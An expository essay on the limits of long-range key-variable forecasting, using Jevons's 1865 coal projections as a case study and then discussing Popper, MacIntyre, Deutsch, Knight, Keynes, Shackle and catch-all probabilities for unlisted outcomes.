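# The limits of forecasting the long-run future from a few key variables

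## What does it mean to forecast from a few key variables?

To make a key-variable forecast, a forecaster chooses a few measurable quantities, estimates how each will change, and derives the outcome from them. Demographers project future populations from births, deaths and migration. Economists project national income decades ahead from labour, capital and productivity, and some AI researchers try to use computing power, money and algorithms to estimate when human-level AI will arrive. A forecast's horizon is the time between when it is made and the date it is about. The forecasts in dispute have horizons of decades, sometimes a century.

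Critics doubt that the method can work at all over such long periods. They argue that there is no known limit to the ideas, goods and technologies that may appear, and that a model with three or four variables can't account for them because nobody can list them now. Defenders reply that some quantities have changed steadily despite a great deal of invention, and that people who must decide now are better off with a rough number than with none.

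To forecast from a few key variables, a forecaster chooses the variables, estimates how fast each one changes, states how the variables combine, and derives the outcome and its date. The English economist William Stanley Jevons took all four steps in *The Coal Question* (1865), when he asked how long cheap coal could sustain British industry.

### A century of coal at 3.5 percent

Jevons used two variables, population and coal use per person. Since 1800 the population had about doubled and total coal use had grown eightfold, so use per person had grown fourfold. He expected each generation to advance by the same proportion as the one before, unless its character or circumstances changed. For his calculations, he combined both variables into a single series, the tons of coal mined in Britain each year, including exports.

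The growth rate was harder to estimate because nobody had counted the coal before 1854. Published guesses from the years around 1850 ran from 31.5 to 56.6 million tons, and the first proper count came to 64.7 million. That left Jevons with ten annual figures from which to project a century. They gave an average growth of 3.26 percent a year. Because trade fluctuated, he also compared two boom years, 1854 and 1861, and got 3.7 percent. He settled on 3.5. The choice matters over a century, since 3.26 percent leads to about 2,070 million tons in 1961 and 3.7 percent to about 3,160 million.

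The variables combine by compound growth. Consumption starts at 83.6 million tons in 1861 and is 83.6 × 1.035^*t* million tons *t* years later. The total over the first *n* years is 83.6 × (1.035^*n* − 1) / 0.035 million tons.

The first formula gives 2,607.5 million tons for 1961. The second gives a total of about 102,700 million tons for the 110 years from 1861. The geologist Edward Hull had estimated that Britain had 83,000 million tons of coal within 4,000 feet of the surface. By the second formula, the running total would pass Hull's estimate in the 104th year, about 1964. Finding half as much coal again would delay that date by less than twelve years, because under compound growth consumption is so large in the last few years.

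The table compares this sum with what the mines produced, in millions of long tons (a long ton is 1.016 metric tonnes). The figures up to 1911 come from *Coal Production for United Kingdom*, a series kept by NBER, an American economic research bureau. The 1961 figure is converted from the 195 million tonnes that a minister reported to Parliament (Hansard, 1978).

| Year | Jevons's sum | Actual output |
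|---|---|---|
| 1861 | 83.6 | 86.0 |
| 1871 | 117.9 | 117.4 |
| 1881 | 166.3 | 154.2 |
| 1891 | 234.7 | 185.5 |
| 1901 | 331.0 | 219.0 |
| 1911 | 466.9 | 271.9 |
| 1961 | 2,607.5 | about 192 |

The small gap in 1861 is a correction for coal that officials had failed to count in South Staffordshire. Jevons knew of the undercount by his second edition but did not think it worth changing his figure. His calculation is almost exact after ten years, but it is one and a half times the real figure after forty years and more than thirteen times the real figure after a hundred. Output peaked in 1913 at 287.4 million long tons, which equals the 292 million metric tonnes given in Our World in Data's *The death of UK coal in five charts* (2019).

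### Projection and forecast

Jevons worked out how much coal Britain would need for constant growth to show that such growth had to stop. His table reached 2,607 million tons a year, but he wrote that "we can never advance to the higher amounts of consumption supposed". On the graph facing his title page, which The Victorian Web describes, he labelled the rising curve as a "supposed" consumption that showed an impossibility.

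Jevons had made a projection, a calculation of what follows if some stated condition holds. A forecast is a claim that something will happen. He also made a forecast a few pages later, much more cautiously, that even if growth met a check within half a century, consumption would by then probably be three or four times what it was. Output rose 3.3 times between 1863, the last year in his data, and 1913, but only 2.6 times between 1865 and the war year 1915, so the verdict on his forecast depends a little on the starting year. He also said that the slowdown must become apparent within a century, and it did so within twenty years.

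It is less clear whether this happened for the reason Jevons gave. He used "exhaustion" to mean deeper mines and more expensive coal, and thought the seams would never literally run out. Coal did become more expensive. A. W. Flux, the economist who edited the third edition of Jevons's book in 1906, put its export price about a quarter above the level of the late 1860s after allowing for a tax, while prices in general had fallen by nearly 30 percent. But annual output never exceeded its 1913 level, so total output over the century to 1961 cannot have been more than about 29,000 million tons, roughly a third of Hull's estimate.

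Readers almost immediately mistook Jevons's projection for a prediction. In 1866, W. E. Gladstone, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, and the philosopher John Stuart Mill drew on the book to urge the country to pay off the national debt while the coal lasted. *The Exhaustion of Coal*, an 1871 article in the Spectator, said Jevons had declared that the coal would in effect be gone in 110 years. Flux complained that two Royal Commissions had also misread the projection and had then faulted Jevons when consumption fell short of it. A century later, readers made a similar mistake with World3, the computer model behind *The Limits to Growth*.

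Official statisticians still insist that projections are not forecasts. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) calculates the population up to a hundred years ahead on specified assumptions about fertility, mortality and migration, and states that the results "are not forecasts". The office adjusts them when trends change (Robards, 2025, *National population projections*). Yet government departments use the same numbers to plan school places and cost state pensions. *The ONS is too optimistic about the UK's demographic prospects*, a commentary from the Social Market Foundation think tank, dismisses the ONS's position as "a distinction without difference".

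Calling a result a "projection" rather than a forecast matters when the author does not believe its assumptions will hold. Jevons did not believe his, and his calculation, though correct as a projection, would have been absurd as a forecast. The word changes very little when an author picks the assumptions that seem most likely and others use the result to plan schools.

### Three ways to be wrong

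Anyone who took the 2,607 million tons as a forecast anyway would have been wrong. In *Don't Feel Bad If You Can't Predict the Future*, a column for Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Peter Denning names two sources of error: the forecaster may put in incorrect values, or the model's assumptions may cease to hold. The second covers two different problems, so a forecast can fail in three ways.

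A forecast fails from a wrong value when the forecaster includes the right variable but misjudges its size or growth rate. Jevons used a growth rate of 3.5 percent. Flux, with forty more years of data, found that growth had averaged about 2 percent over the last thirty of them.

A forecast has a missing variable when its model leaves out something that decided the outcome. For British coal, this was mainly other fuels. Coal met more than 95 percent of the country's energy demand in 1900, about 90 percent in 1950, almost half in 1970 and less than 3 percent by 2023, according to Our World in Data. The historian Paul Warde, in *Facing the challenge of climate change*, puts oil at around 2 percent of energy supply in 1920 and 50 percent in 1972. Natural gas, and to a lesser extent nuclear power and renewables, displaced much of the remaining coal. British mines produced 120,000 tonnes in 2025,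 according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *DUKES 2026 Chapter 2* (2026).

A forecaster may have considered a factor that the model leaves out. Jevons's calculation included no substitutes for coal, but he gave a whole chapter to possible ones and rejected them one after another. One large ironworks would have needed a thousand windmills. Petroleum was better than coal for many purposes, but it cost about £15 a ton and its supply was "far more limited and uncertain". Electricity only carried power that a steam engine had to generate first, and he was right about that for a long time, since British power stations went on burning mostly coal. He also allowed, in half a sentence, that somebody might one day discover a source of power then unknown.

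A forecast fails through a changed relation when it uses the right variables but the link between them changes. Jevons thought it obvious that if iron, cotton and trade kept multiplying, coal must multiply too. The figures of his day supported him, because British industry was using more and more energy per unit of output. Warde dates the peak of that trend to 1883, eighteen years after Jevons's book. Since then, energy use per unit of output has fallen by more than two thirds. *The Role of Energy Quality in Shaping Long-Term Energy Intensity in Europe* (Gentvilaite, Kander and Warde, 2014) finds the same rise and fall for Europe as a whole.

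Jevons expected better engines to double or triple the work got from a ton of coal within a century. He argued that cheaper power would make people use more coal in total, an effect economists now call the Jevons paradox. Britain's history gives his argument some support, since Warde finds that energy use per person there is about a third higher than in the 1880s. But Jevons did not foresee that income would grow so much faster than energy use.

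In practice the three kinds of error overlap. Flux suspected that growth had been so fast before 1865 because steam engines were still spreading through industry and transport, and that keeping a steam-driven economy going needed less. If so, 3.5 percent was an accurate measurement of a temporary phase, and the error could count as either a wrong value or a changed relation. Oil does not explain why output stopped growing in 1913, since coal still had nearly the whole market. The changed relation probably contributed more, along with a world war that the forecast also left out.

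Correcting the growth rate alone would not have made the forecast accurate, because output tripled and then fell, and no constant rate can describe that. At 2 percent a year from the same start, output in 1961 would be about 606 million tons, still three times the real figure. A rate of 0.8 percent connects the real figures for 1861 and 1961, but nobody could have measured it in 1865, and it gives a 1913 output of about 130 million tons, less than half of what the mines raised.

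### Why people forecast this way all the same

Dionysius Lardner, a popular writer on science, had told his readers not to fear running out of coal, because "other and more powerful mechanical agents" would replace it long before then. Jevons quoted the passage to mock it, but Lardner turned out to be closer to the truth than Jevons about the broad direction. However, Lardner gave no date, no quantity and no reason to expect one new source of power rather than another, so his forecast would not have helped a Chancellor considering the national debt in 1866.

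A key-variable forecast at least states its assumptions, so others can question and check it. Anyone can see that Jevons assumed 3.5 percent growth, and can object to it. Forty years later, Flux reran the calculation with a new rate and found that even 2 percent led to some 1,500 million tons a year by the end of the twentieth century, which he thought as unattainable as Jevons's figure. People also have to make decisions before they have better knowledge. A ministry has to provide school places for children who are not yet born, and it must decide how many schools to build whether or not it estimates the number of children.

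Some people in 1866 thought this reasoning had a limit. The Spectator's *A coalowner on coal* (2019), a reprint from June of that year, granted that politicians might plan for their grandchildren, but held that nobody could foresee the circumstances of a thousand years hence. Jevons wrote that new applications of coal were "of an unlimited character", and so let demand for it grow without end, but he treated the sources of power as a short list that he could examine and declare complete. The economist Julian Simon later argued against Jevons that human ingenuity also keeps producing substitutes and new resources.

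The dispute over this method is about whether better estimates could prevent failures like these or whether the method makes them unavoidable. More data would have improved the estimate of the growth rate. A more careful forecaster might have given petroleum some weight, since Jevons had listed it, and might have asked how long industry would keep needing more coal for each unit of output. But if the long run depends mostly on things that nobody could have listed, a condition some economists call radical uncertainty, then even the most careful estimates would not have been enough.

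## Does the growth of knowledge make the future unpredictable in principle?

In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, the philosopher of science Karl Popper wrote that he had shown, "for strictly logical reasons", that nobody can predict the future course of history. This would mean that better estimates could never be enough. He was arguing against historicism, his name for the belief that history follows laws that let people predict its next stages. He was thinking mainly of Marxism, but his argument applies equally to an economist who forecasts the next century from population and productivity.

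### Popper's argument

*Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post about the preface, gives the argument in five steps. The first three carry the weight:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history.

Popper then inferred that no scientific theory of historical development can support predictions, and that historicism therefore collapses.

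Few people dispute the first premise. For example, later advances in using oil and gas strongly affected how much coal Britain burned.

Popper defends the second premise by arguing that we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow. If someone in 1957 had predicted the internet, with good grounds and a clear account of how it would work, they would already have had the knowledge that engineers discovered later. The discovery would then have happened in 1957.

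Popper found this convincing but admitted it was not a proof. He published the proof in *The Open Universe* (1982), where it is meant to show that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. To find out what it will calculate next year, a machine has to go through the calculation, and by then there is nothing left to predict. Popper extended the result to whole societies of predictors who exchange their findings.

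Popper did not think his argument ruled out all social prediction. Economists can still test a theory by predicting that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. The argument rules out predicting events only to the extent that they are "influenced by the growth of our knowledge". Jevons's calculation is therefore still valid as a projection of what would follow from his assumptions, but not as a forecast for 1961.

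New knowledge can make even conditional predictions fail, because it can change how the conditions affect the result. For example, more efficient machines helped make the prediction "If industry grows, coal use will grow with it" false.

### Predicting the wheel

The moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre (2021) retells an example he credits to Popper in *Tras la Virtud*, the Spanish edition of his 1981 book *After Virtue*. In the Stone Age, one person predicts to another that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes a rim, spokes, a hub and an axle, then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because describing it amounted to inventing it.

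MacIntyre's conclusion covers any discovery that consists in working out a radically new concept. He includes the word "radically" to answer the objection that Jules Verne wrote about flying machines before anyone had built an aeroplane, and that the myth of Icarus is far older. MacIntyre replies that anyone who knows what a bird is and what a machine is can combine the two, so the concept of a flying machine was new but not radically new. He also says that his argument concerns predictions with rational grounds, which Verne's lacked.

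The restriction considerably narrows what the argument covers. Petroleum was not a radically new concept in 1865; Jevons discussed it by name but misjudged it. Some discoveries also confirm ideas that people have already stated in full. Physicists, for example, described the Higgs boson in 1964 and found it in 2012.

MacIntyre also argues that the future of mathematics is unpredictable as a matter of logic. He thinks a program that predicts which unproved formulas mathematicians will prove in the next ten years would need a procedure for telling provable formulas from the rest, and the logician Alonzo Church showed that no procedure can do this for every formula in a system as rich as arithmetic. MacIntyre's conclusion doesn't follow, because Church's theorem excludes a method that always answers correctly, while a forecaster only needs to be right fairly often about some of the formulas.

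His other three sources of unpredictability do not involve discovery. First, people cannot predict decisions they have yet to make. An observer might predict those decisions, but cannot predict the observer's own later decisions or how they will affect the people being observed. Second, people try to outguess one another and hide their intentions, as players do in a game. Third, trivial accidents, such as a general's cold on the day of a battle, can have large effects.

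Even so, he thinks that much of social life is predictable. His examples are that people keep to timetables, colds are more common in winter, class affects schooling, and putting more qualified scientists on a well-defined problem makes an early solution more likely. He also accepts that scholars can explain why discoveries are frequent in some periods, and cites work from Francis Galton to Derek de Solla Price, who found in 1963 that the scientific literature had been doubling every ten to fifteen years. So the pace of discovery may be regular even where nobody can predict what will be discovered.

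In *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972), MacIntyre argued that scientific explanation needs a kind of predictability that social events lack, so attempts to explain them scientifically must fail. Morrison (1972), in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?*, rejected this position, which would mean that there could never be a social science. Taylor (1972), in *A Response to MacIntyre*, agreed with much of MacIntyre's position but traced the unpredictability to people's understanding of themselves, which helps make events what they are. If Taylor is right, a forecast can fail without any scientific discovery, because people have come to see something differently.

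### Prediction and prophecy

The physicist David Deutsch, a follower of Popper, defines a prediction as a conclusion that follows from a good explanation, meaning one that is hard to vary while still accounting for the facts. He distinguishes this from prophecy, which is claiming to know something that depends on knowledge nobody has yet.

In *Against Bayesianism*, Deutsch used energy in 1900 to explain to the interviewer Joe Walker why the future of civilisation is unpredictable in principle. Physicists had only recently discovered radioactivity and did not know that it could produce energy, so nobody could have included nuclear power in a forecast. Someone who had magically learned of it might have concluded that the world would need much less fossil fuel after 1950 and that carbon dioxide would not build up. That forecast would also have been wrong, because it would still have lacked another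 variable, the rise of an environmental movement that stigmatised nuclear energy.

Deutsch also holds that nobody can know in advance which parts of the future will be affected by the growth of knowledge. Astronomers can predict the orbit of Mars, but only if nobody moves the planet. He does not think this makes the prediction useless, because moving Mars would take extreme changes in the human condition, whereas people are already altering the atmosphere. How far to trust a prediction therefore depends on what we can explain about the things that might interfere with it.

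Forecasters can respond to this unpredictability by giving probabilities instead of a single outcome. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at roughly one in six. Deutsch told Walker that nobody should use such figures to set priorities. He accepts a probability if a good explanation supplies it, as for a collision with an asteroid from the asteroid belt, but he knows of no way to estimate the probability of a collision with an object from elsewhere in the galaxy.

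Deutsch's rejection of probabilities for future inventions goes beyond what Popper's argument establishes. Someone who gives fusion power a 30 percent chance of reaching the market by 2050 does not claim to know how to build the reactor, so the forecast involves no contradiction. To reject the figure, Deutsch needs the further premise that every legitimate probability must come from an explanation. People who treat a probability as a degree of belief, revealed by the odds a person would accept, deny that premise. They still have to explain how to handle outcomes nobody has listed.

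### Colour television and europium

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch recalls a colleague in the 1970s who thought colour television would not last. The picture tubes needed europium, a rare element, to produce red light. Known reserves were enough for a few hundred million more sets, and the colleague expected the world to return to black and white after that. Deutsch asked him how he knew that nobody would find more europium or make a colour tube without it. The colleague answered that it was a miracle that even one element had the right properties.

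He was right about the tubes, since by 2011 nobody had found another red phosphor. But Deutsch was writing on a liquid-crystal screen, which needs no picture tube. By then mines had also produced enough europium to give everyone on Earth a dozen screens of the old type. Deutsch added that his screen contained no europium, which is doubtful because the fluorescent lamps behind many flat screens of the period used it.

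The colleague based the forecast on two key variables, the amount of europium in the ground and the amount in each set. The figure for the reserves was wrong, and the forecast left out the liquid-crystal screen, whose arrival also changed how demand for europium depended on the number of screens.

Deutsch offers the story as an example of unforeseeable knowledge, but it only partly supports him. A better estimate of the reserves would have shown the forecast to be wrong, even without a new invention. People could also already imagine liquid-crystal displays, since the American company RCA had demonstrated them in 1968.

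At the time, Deutsch thought it would be a strange coincidence if the laws of physics allowed colour television only by means of one rare element. This gave him a reason to expect that there was another way to make it, although he could not have said what it was.

### Knowing the winner without knowing the moves

Anyone can predict that a chess grandmaster will beat a novice, even though the novice cannot foresee the grandmaster's moves. A novice who could foresee them would play just as well. The Elo rating system, which chess federations use, quantifies this prediction. If the stronger player's rating is *d* points higher, that player's expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), where a win counts as one and a draw as half. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 0.91. This method forecasts results from one key variable, the difference in ratings, and it works even though the players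 may come up with ideas that nobody has tried before.

Popperians reply that the forecaster understands chess, where the rules fix in advance what counts as winning and there are thousands of earlier games to learn from. They accept that small amounts of new knowledge in a narrow field may be predictable, but say that history has no fixed rules and has happened only once. This is a fair description of history, but in making this reply they give up the claim that new knowledge makes outcomes unpredictable for purely logical reasons. How closely some part of the future resembles a game is then an empirical question.

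People can also predict that somebody will solve a problem without knowing the solution. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* mentions people who foresaw television at the start of the twentieth century but had no idea how to make a set. Popperians can accept this as well. It is much easier to predict that physicists will one day unify quantum mechanics and general relativity than to write down the theory.

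Deutsch has made such a prediction himself. When Walker reminded him of a passage in his own book about people achieving immortality within the next few lifetimes, Deutsch answered that promising to solve the problem within a set number of years would be a prophecy, and a mistake. He stood by the conjecture that people can overcome ageing, because he knows of no law of nature that prevents it. But this kind of argument gives no date, and a date is usually what people want from a key-variable forecast.

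It also covers only the problems that people can already state, and people in the past could not have stated some of the problems that came later. A passage quoted in First Things' *What Science Cannot Know* points out that Aristotle could not have pondered quantum electrodynamics, and that the Romans could not have predicted what computers would do to society.

Mises Wire makes the more basic objection that Popper's second premise is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means knowledge that nobody has yet, then nobody has it now, but it does not follow that there will be any. By the same reasoning, a professor could tell a class that they are bound to get some answers wrong because nobody can know the answers they don't know.

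The article grants that the past was full of discoveries nobody expected and that the future probably will be too. But this expectation about the future is itself inferred from the past. Popper stated his premise conditionally ("if there is such a thing as growing human knowledge"). Applying it to the next hundred years requires forecasting that knowledge will keep growing and keep mattering.

### Many discoveries together

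The combined effect of many discoveries may be roughly predictable even if the individual discoveries are not, just as insurers can estimate how many of their customers will die next year without knowing which ones. Suppose that *n* independent discoveries each add to productivity by an amount with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. The expected total is *nμ*, and its typical relative error is *σ*/(*μ*√*n*), so the relative error for a hundred discoveries is a tenth of the error for one.

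Forecasters can rely on the average effect of many discoveries only if the discoveries are independent and no single one dwarfs the rest. The steam engine led to many other inventions, so neither condition is safe to assume over a century. A forecaster who uses the average anyway is assuming either that nothing of that size will arrive, or that such discoveries happen often enough to be included in the average already.

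Societies may also be predictable in outline. Lohse (2024), in *Social Emergence and Unpredictability*, notes that social scientists hope to predict roughly, and with some probability, how a group will develop, and that nobody expects them to say exactly what it will do on a given day. The paper describes models by the economist Thomas Schelling in which residents of two types each want no more than, say, 70 percent of their neighbours to be of the other type. From a random start, they repeatedly end up in separate districts. Nobody can deduce this pattern directly from the rules, but a computer can simulate it before it appears in a real town.

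The models are good evidence that complicated interactions need not prevent prediction. But Schelling's residents never invent anything, so the models are not evidence for or against Popper's premise about new knowledge.

### A predictor from outside

Popper's proof applies to predictors trying to predict their own future knowledge, not to an outsider who knows more. An engineer from a city with electric power could have told villagers without it much of what they would learn over the next twenty years, because other people already knew it. A good part of Popper's argument therefore does not apply to forecasts for poorer countries that are adopting existing technology.

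Any human who forecasts the future of the whole world belongs to the society being forecast. Forecasters also change that society when they publish, as Jevons did when Gladstone took up his book. The philosopher Michael Scriven argued in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* that even an outsider can fail to predict a person who wants to defeat the prediction. If that person has the same information and calculating power as the predictor, they can work out the prediction and do something else. Societies rarely try to defeat predictions, but they do react to warnings.

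### The dispute over longtermism

Longtermism is the view that improving the far future should be a main moral priority today. Its supporters sometimes compare actions by their expected effects over thousands of years or more, and Popperian critics have used the 1957 argument against them.

Longtermists reply that the same reasoning would rule out planning for climate change. The damage in 2100 depends on future batteries, carbon capture and politics, which nobody can foresee, yet few people conclude that governments should do nothing. The critics answer that climate change is a well-defined problem with measurements that can be projected forward, and that climate forecasts are conditional in the way Popper allowed. They say that no data could correct a bad guess about the far future.

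Longtermists see only a difference of degree. They add that forecasts based only on well-measured variables, such as the biologist Paul Ehrlich's 1968 warning of mass famine in *The Population Bomb*, have a poor record.

The critics' better argument is about data, and it gets stronger as the forecast horizon lengthens. But it doesn't depend on Popper's proof, because it would hold even if a predictor could foresee its own results, as long as nobody could check a forecast in time to learn from it.

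### What the argument rules out

Popper's argument rules out predicting the content of a radically new discovery, such as a theory or design. It also rules out a well-grounded forecast of any outcome that depends on such a discovery. In 1900, for example, no one could have had good grounds for predicting nuclear power's future share of the world's energy. The argument therefore applies mainly to forecasts that fail because they omit a variable or because new knowledge changes how the variables are related. It has little to do with errors in the variables' values.

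Even if future discoveries cannot be predicted, rates of technological improvement may still be. Someone can estimate how fast the price of light will fall without knowing who will invent the next lamp. Some technologies have improved at a steady rate for decades, but forecasters cannot determine by logic alone which rates will last.

It also doesn't rule out forecasting an outcome that many different discoveries could produce. Jevons rejected the substitutes for coal one by one. Suppose he had instead given each of ten substitutes a 20 percent chance of succeeding within a century. If their chances were independent, the probability that at least one would succeed would have been 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 percent. Substitutes he could not have listed would have raised it further.

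The ten chances are guesses of the kind Deutsch rejects, and the true chance that at least one substitute succeeds would be much lower if they all faced the same obstacle. Still, Jevons could have concluded, as Lardner did, that something would replace coal, even if he didn't know what. He still would not have known how much coal Britain would burn in the meantime, which the Chancellor needed to know.

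## Can a probability be given to an outcome nobody has listed?

Jevons could have put a probability on petroleum replacing coal, but not on nuclear power, which nobody in 1865 had conceived of. At most, he could have assigned some probability to "a source of power nobody has thought of". Economists and philosophers still disagree about whether such a probability is meaningful.

### Risk and uncertainty

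In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty, two words that people used interchangeably. By his definition, risk applies where people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar cases, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past records, as with house fires. Uncertainty applies where nobody can form such a group, usually because the situation is close to unique.

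He drew the line less sharply than his reputation suggests. He thought that someone facing a single uncertain decision still expresses their opinion as a probability and acts on it like any other probability, and that even true uncertainties become somewhat more regular in groups. But he allowed for events "so revolutionary and unexpected" that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error of judgement.

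The British economist John Maynard Keynes published *A Treatise on Probability* in the same year. Dow (2019) explains in *Risk and uncertainty* that Keynes regarded measurable risk as a special case and uncertain knowledge as the norm. He thought uncertainty came in degrees and depended partly on the "weight" of an argument, which is roughly the amount of relevant evidence behind it. Someone might give even odds to heads on a coin they have tossed a thousand times and to either player winning a tennis match between two strangers, but the judgment about the coin has far more weight.

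In *The General Theory of Employment*, Keynes (1937) wrote that roulette was not uncertain in his sense, that life expectancy was only slightly so, and that the weather was only moderately so. His examples of uncertain matters were the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead, the obsolescence of a new invention and the position of wealthy people in the society of 1970. He saw no scientific basis for calculating any probability in these cases: "We simply do not know." Anyone who extends a growth rate for a century follows the habits Keynes saw in people who have to act anyway. They treat the present as a better guide to the future than experience justifies, and largely ignore changes whose character they know nothing about.

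Most of Keynes's examples have outcomes that anyone can list. War either breaks out by a given date or does not, and copper will have some price. Keynes argued that the evidence gave no basis for assigning probabilities to these outcomes. The obsolescence of an invention is a harder case, because it may depend on a replacement that nobody has imagined.

### Odds on everything

Between the wars, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti worked out the view of probability as a degree of belief. On this view, Keynes's missing evidence is no obstacle, because anyone can name the odds they would accept. The odds only have to be consistent. Suppose someone will pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if war comes within ten years, and also 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it does not. They spend £1.20 and collect £1 whatever happens. To avoid a certain loss of this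 kind, known as a Dutch book, a person must give a complete set of exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to one.

The American statistician L. J. Savage derived probabilities of this kind from axioms about rational choice. His collaborator Milton Friedman later wrote that economists may treat people as if they assigned probabilities "to every conceivable event", and dismissed Knight's distinction as invalid. In *Radical uncertainty*, a 2016 column for the Financial Times, the British economist John Kay objected that Friedman could not have put a probability on the smartphone in 1976, because he would not have understood a description of one. That is probably unfair, since Friedman knew what telephones and computers were, and by MacIntyre's test a combination of familiar things is not a radically new concept. But Friedman's claim covers only "conceivable" events, which leaves out everything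 that nobody has conceived.

Savage was more cautious than Friedman. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he confined his theory to "small worlds", in which a person can list beforehand every relevant state of affairs and the result of each action in each state. He thought no one could treat the whole world this way, even to plan a picnic or a game of chess. Derbyshire (2026), in *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*, puts the restriction in symbols. If *θ*₁ to *θ*ₘ are the outcomes someone has listed and *ε* is all the others, every possible outcome belongs to *θ*₁ ∪ … ∪ *θ*ₘ ∪ *ε*. Working in a small world means assuming that *ε* is negligible. A forecaster can often assume this when predicting next month's coal output, but can hardly do so when predicting output over the next century.

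### Shackle's incomplete list

The English economist G. L. S. Shackle made the missing outcomes his main objection to using probability. He pointed out in *Economic Expectations* that a probability is a share of a fixed total, so a person can only hand out the shares after deciding that the list is complete. Suppose a Victorian forecaster gives coal a probability of 0.7 of being the main fuel in a century's time, petroleum 0.2 and wind 0.1. These add up to 1, which leaves nothing for uranium. If someone then suggests a fourth source, the forecaster can give it a probability only by taking some from the other three, even without having learned anything about them.

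Shackle also doubted that records of past businesses could supply probabilities for a new one. Statistics describe what happens over many trials under the same conditions, but fashions, taxes and technology would change before anyone could open the same factory a hundred times.

The economist G. L. S. Shackle proposed measuring "potential surprise" instead of probability. A person rates how surprised they would be by each outcome, from zero for not at all to a maximum for completely astonished. The scores don't have to add up to a fixed total, so any number of outcomes can score zero, and a new outcome can be added without changing the other scores. The disadvantage is that nobody can work out from the scores how often to expect an outcome.

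John Kay and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, revived this tradition in *Radical Uncertainty* (2020). They replace Knight's distinction with one between resolvable and radical uncertainty. Uncertainty is resolvable if people can remove it by looking something up or describe it with a known probability distribution, and radical if they can do neither. Under radical uncertainty, they write, "We often do not even know the kinds of things that might happen."

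John Kay thinks the outcomes that cannot be given a probability include many that people can imagine. His article *Radical Uncertainty* discusses the book of that name, in which he and Mervyn King wrote that people must expect an epidemic caused by a virus that does not yet exist. After the coronavirus pandemic began, Kay still thought it senseless to ask what the probability had been of an outbreak in Wuhan in December 2019. According to the Dutch book argument, people whose bets don't follow consistent probabilities can be led to accept a set of bets that is certain to lose. Kay replies that sensible people refuse most bets, so nobody can exploit their lack of odds.

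A government can't always avoid a decision the way a private person can refuse a bet. When Gladstone urged Parliament to pay off debt while the coal lasted, he was in effect betting on how long it would last. But his choice shows only that he thought the danger large enough to justify the cost, which fits a wide range of probabilities. Kay and King themselves made a confident forecast about something nobody could describe when they wrote that people "must expect" a new virus. They could do so because new diseases have appeared many times before.

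### The catch-all

The simplest way to complete an incomplete list is to add the entry "something not on this list". This catch-all has a long history in risk analysis. Derbyshire recounts that Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in the first full paper in the journal Risk Analysis, imagined a critic who would never trust any list of accident scenarios because of those its compilers had not thought of. They recommended a category for all other scenarios but acknowledged that someone still had to decide how much probability to give it.

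Philosophers have also struggled to assign a probability to the catch-all, the possibility that none of the listed outcomes is true. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson (2024) quotes Wesley Salmon on the "utter intractability" of this probability, and several later writers who see no principled way to choose a figure. She thinks they are wrong to reject the catch-all for this reason. In her example, someone who has never heard of short stories receives a wrapped book and wonders whether it contains a novel or poems. On her account, "neither a novel nor poems" was already a possibility for this person, and learning about short stories lets them divide it into more specific possibilities.

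Her defence is persuasive as far as the probability itself goes. Bayesians treat probabilities as degrees of belief and revise them as evidence comes in. Many of them let a person start from any figures that add up to one, so they can hardly object that the figure for the catch-all is a guess.

A guessed probability for "something else" causes more trouble when evidence arrives. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of a hypothesis *H* after an observation *E* as *P*(*E*|*H*)*P*(*H*) / *P*(*E*), where *P*(*E*|*H*) is how probable the observation would be if *H* were true. A definite theory gives some idea of *P*(*E*|*H*), but "something else" does not, because it covers theories that would make the observation certain and others that would make it impossible.

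Suppose a forecaster gives 0.6 to "coal will remain the main fuel", 0.3 to "petroleum will replace it" and 0.1 to "something else will". Coal use then stops growing for ten years. The forecaster thinks this had a probability of 0.1 if coal is to remain the main fuel and 0.2 if petroleum is to replace it. Call the unknown probability under "something else" *x*. The catch-all's new probability is

0.1*x* / (0.06 + 0.06 + 0.1*x*),

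which is zero if *x* is 0 and about 0.45 if *x* is 1. The observation could therefore rule out an unlisted fuel or make one more than four times as likely, depending on a number that the forecaster has no way to estimate.

The listed fuels can still be compared with each other. Coal began twice as probable as petroleum, and the two are now equally probable, whatever *x* is. So Salmon suggested comparing the theories people have, without trying to calculate the probability of the rest. That may be enough for a scientist choosing between two theories, but a forecaster also needs to know how likely it is that both are wrong.

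People also tend to give the catch-all too little probability. In Derbyshire's example, someone estimating the chance of being late tomorrow typically gives a lower figure than the total they would reach by considering oversleeping, traffic and chance meetings one at a time. If the catch-all proves too small, the forecaster has to cut the probabilities of known dangers to make room for new ones, and officials may then give the known dangers less attention than they deserve.

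### Counting past surprises

In some cases, data can show how large the catch-all should be. Alan Turing worked out a method while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. If someone has made *n* observations and *N*₁ kinds have turned up exactly once, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is

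*N*₁ / *n*.

A naturalist who has caught 40 beetles, with ten species represented by a single beetle each, should estimate the probability that the next beetle belongs to a new species as 10/40, or 0.25. The naturalist can make this estimate without knowing which species are missing or how many there are.

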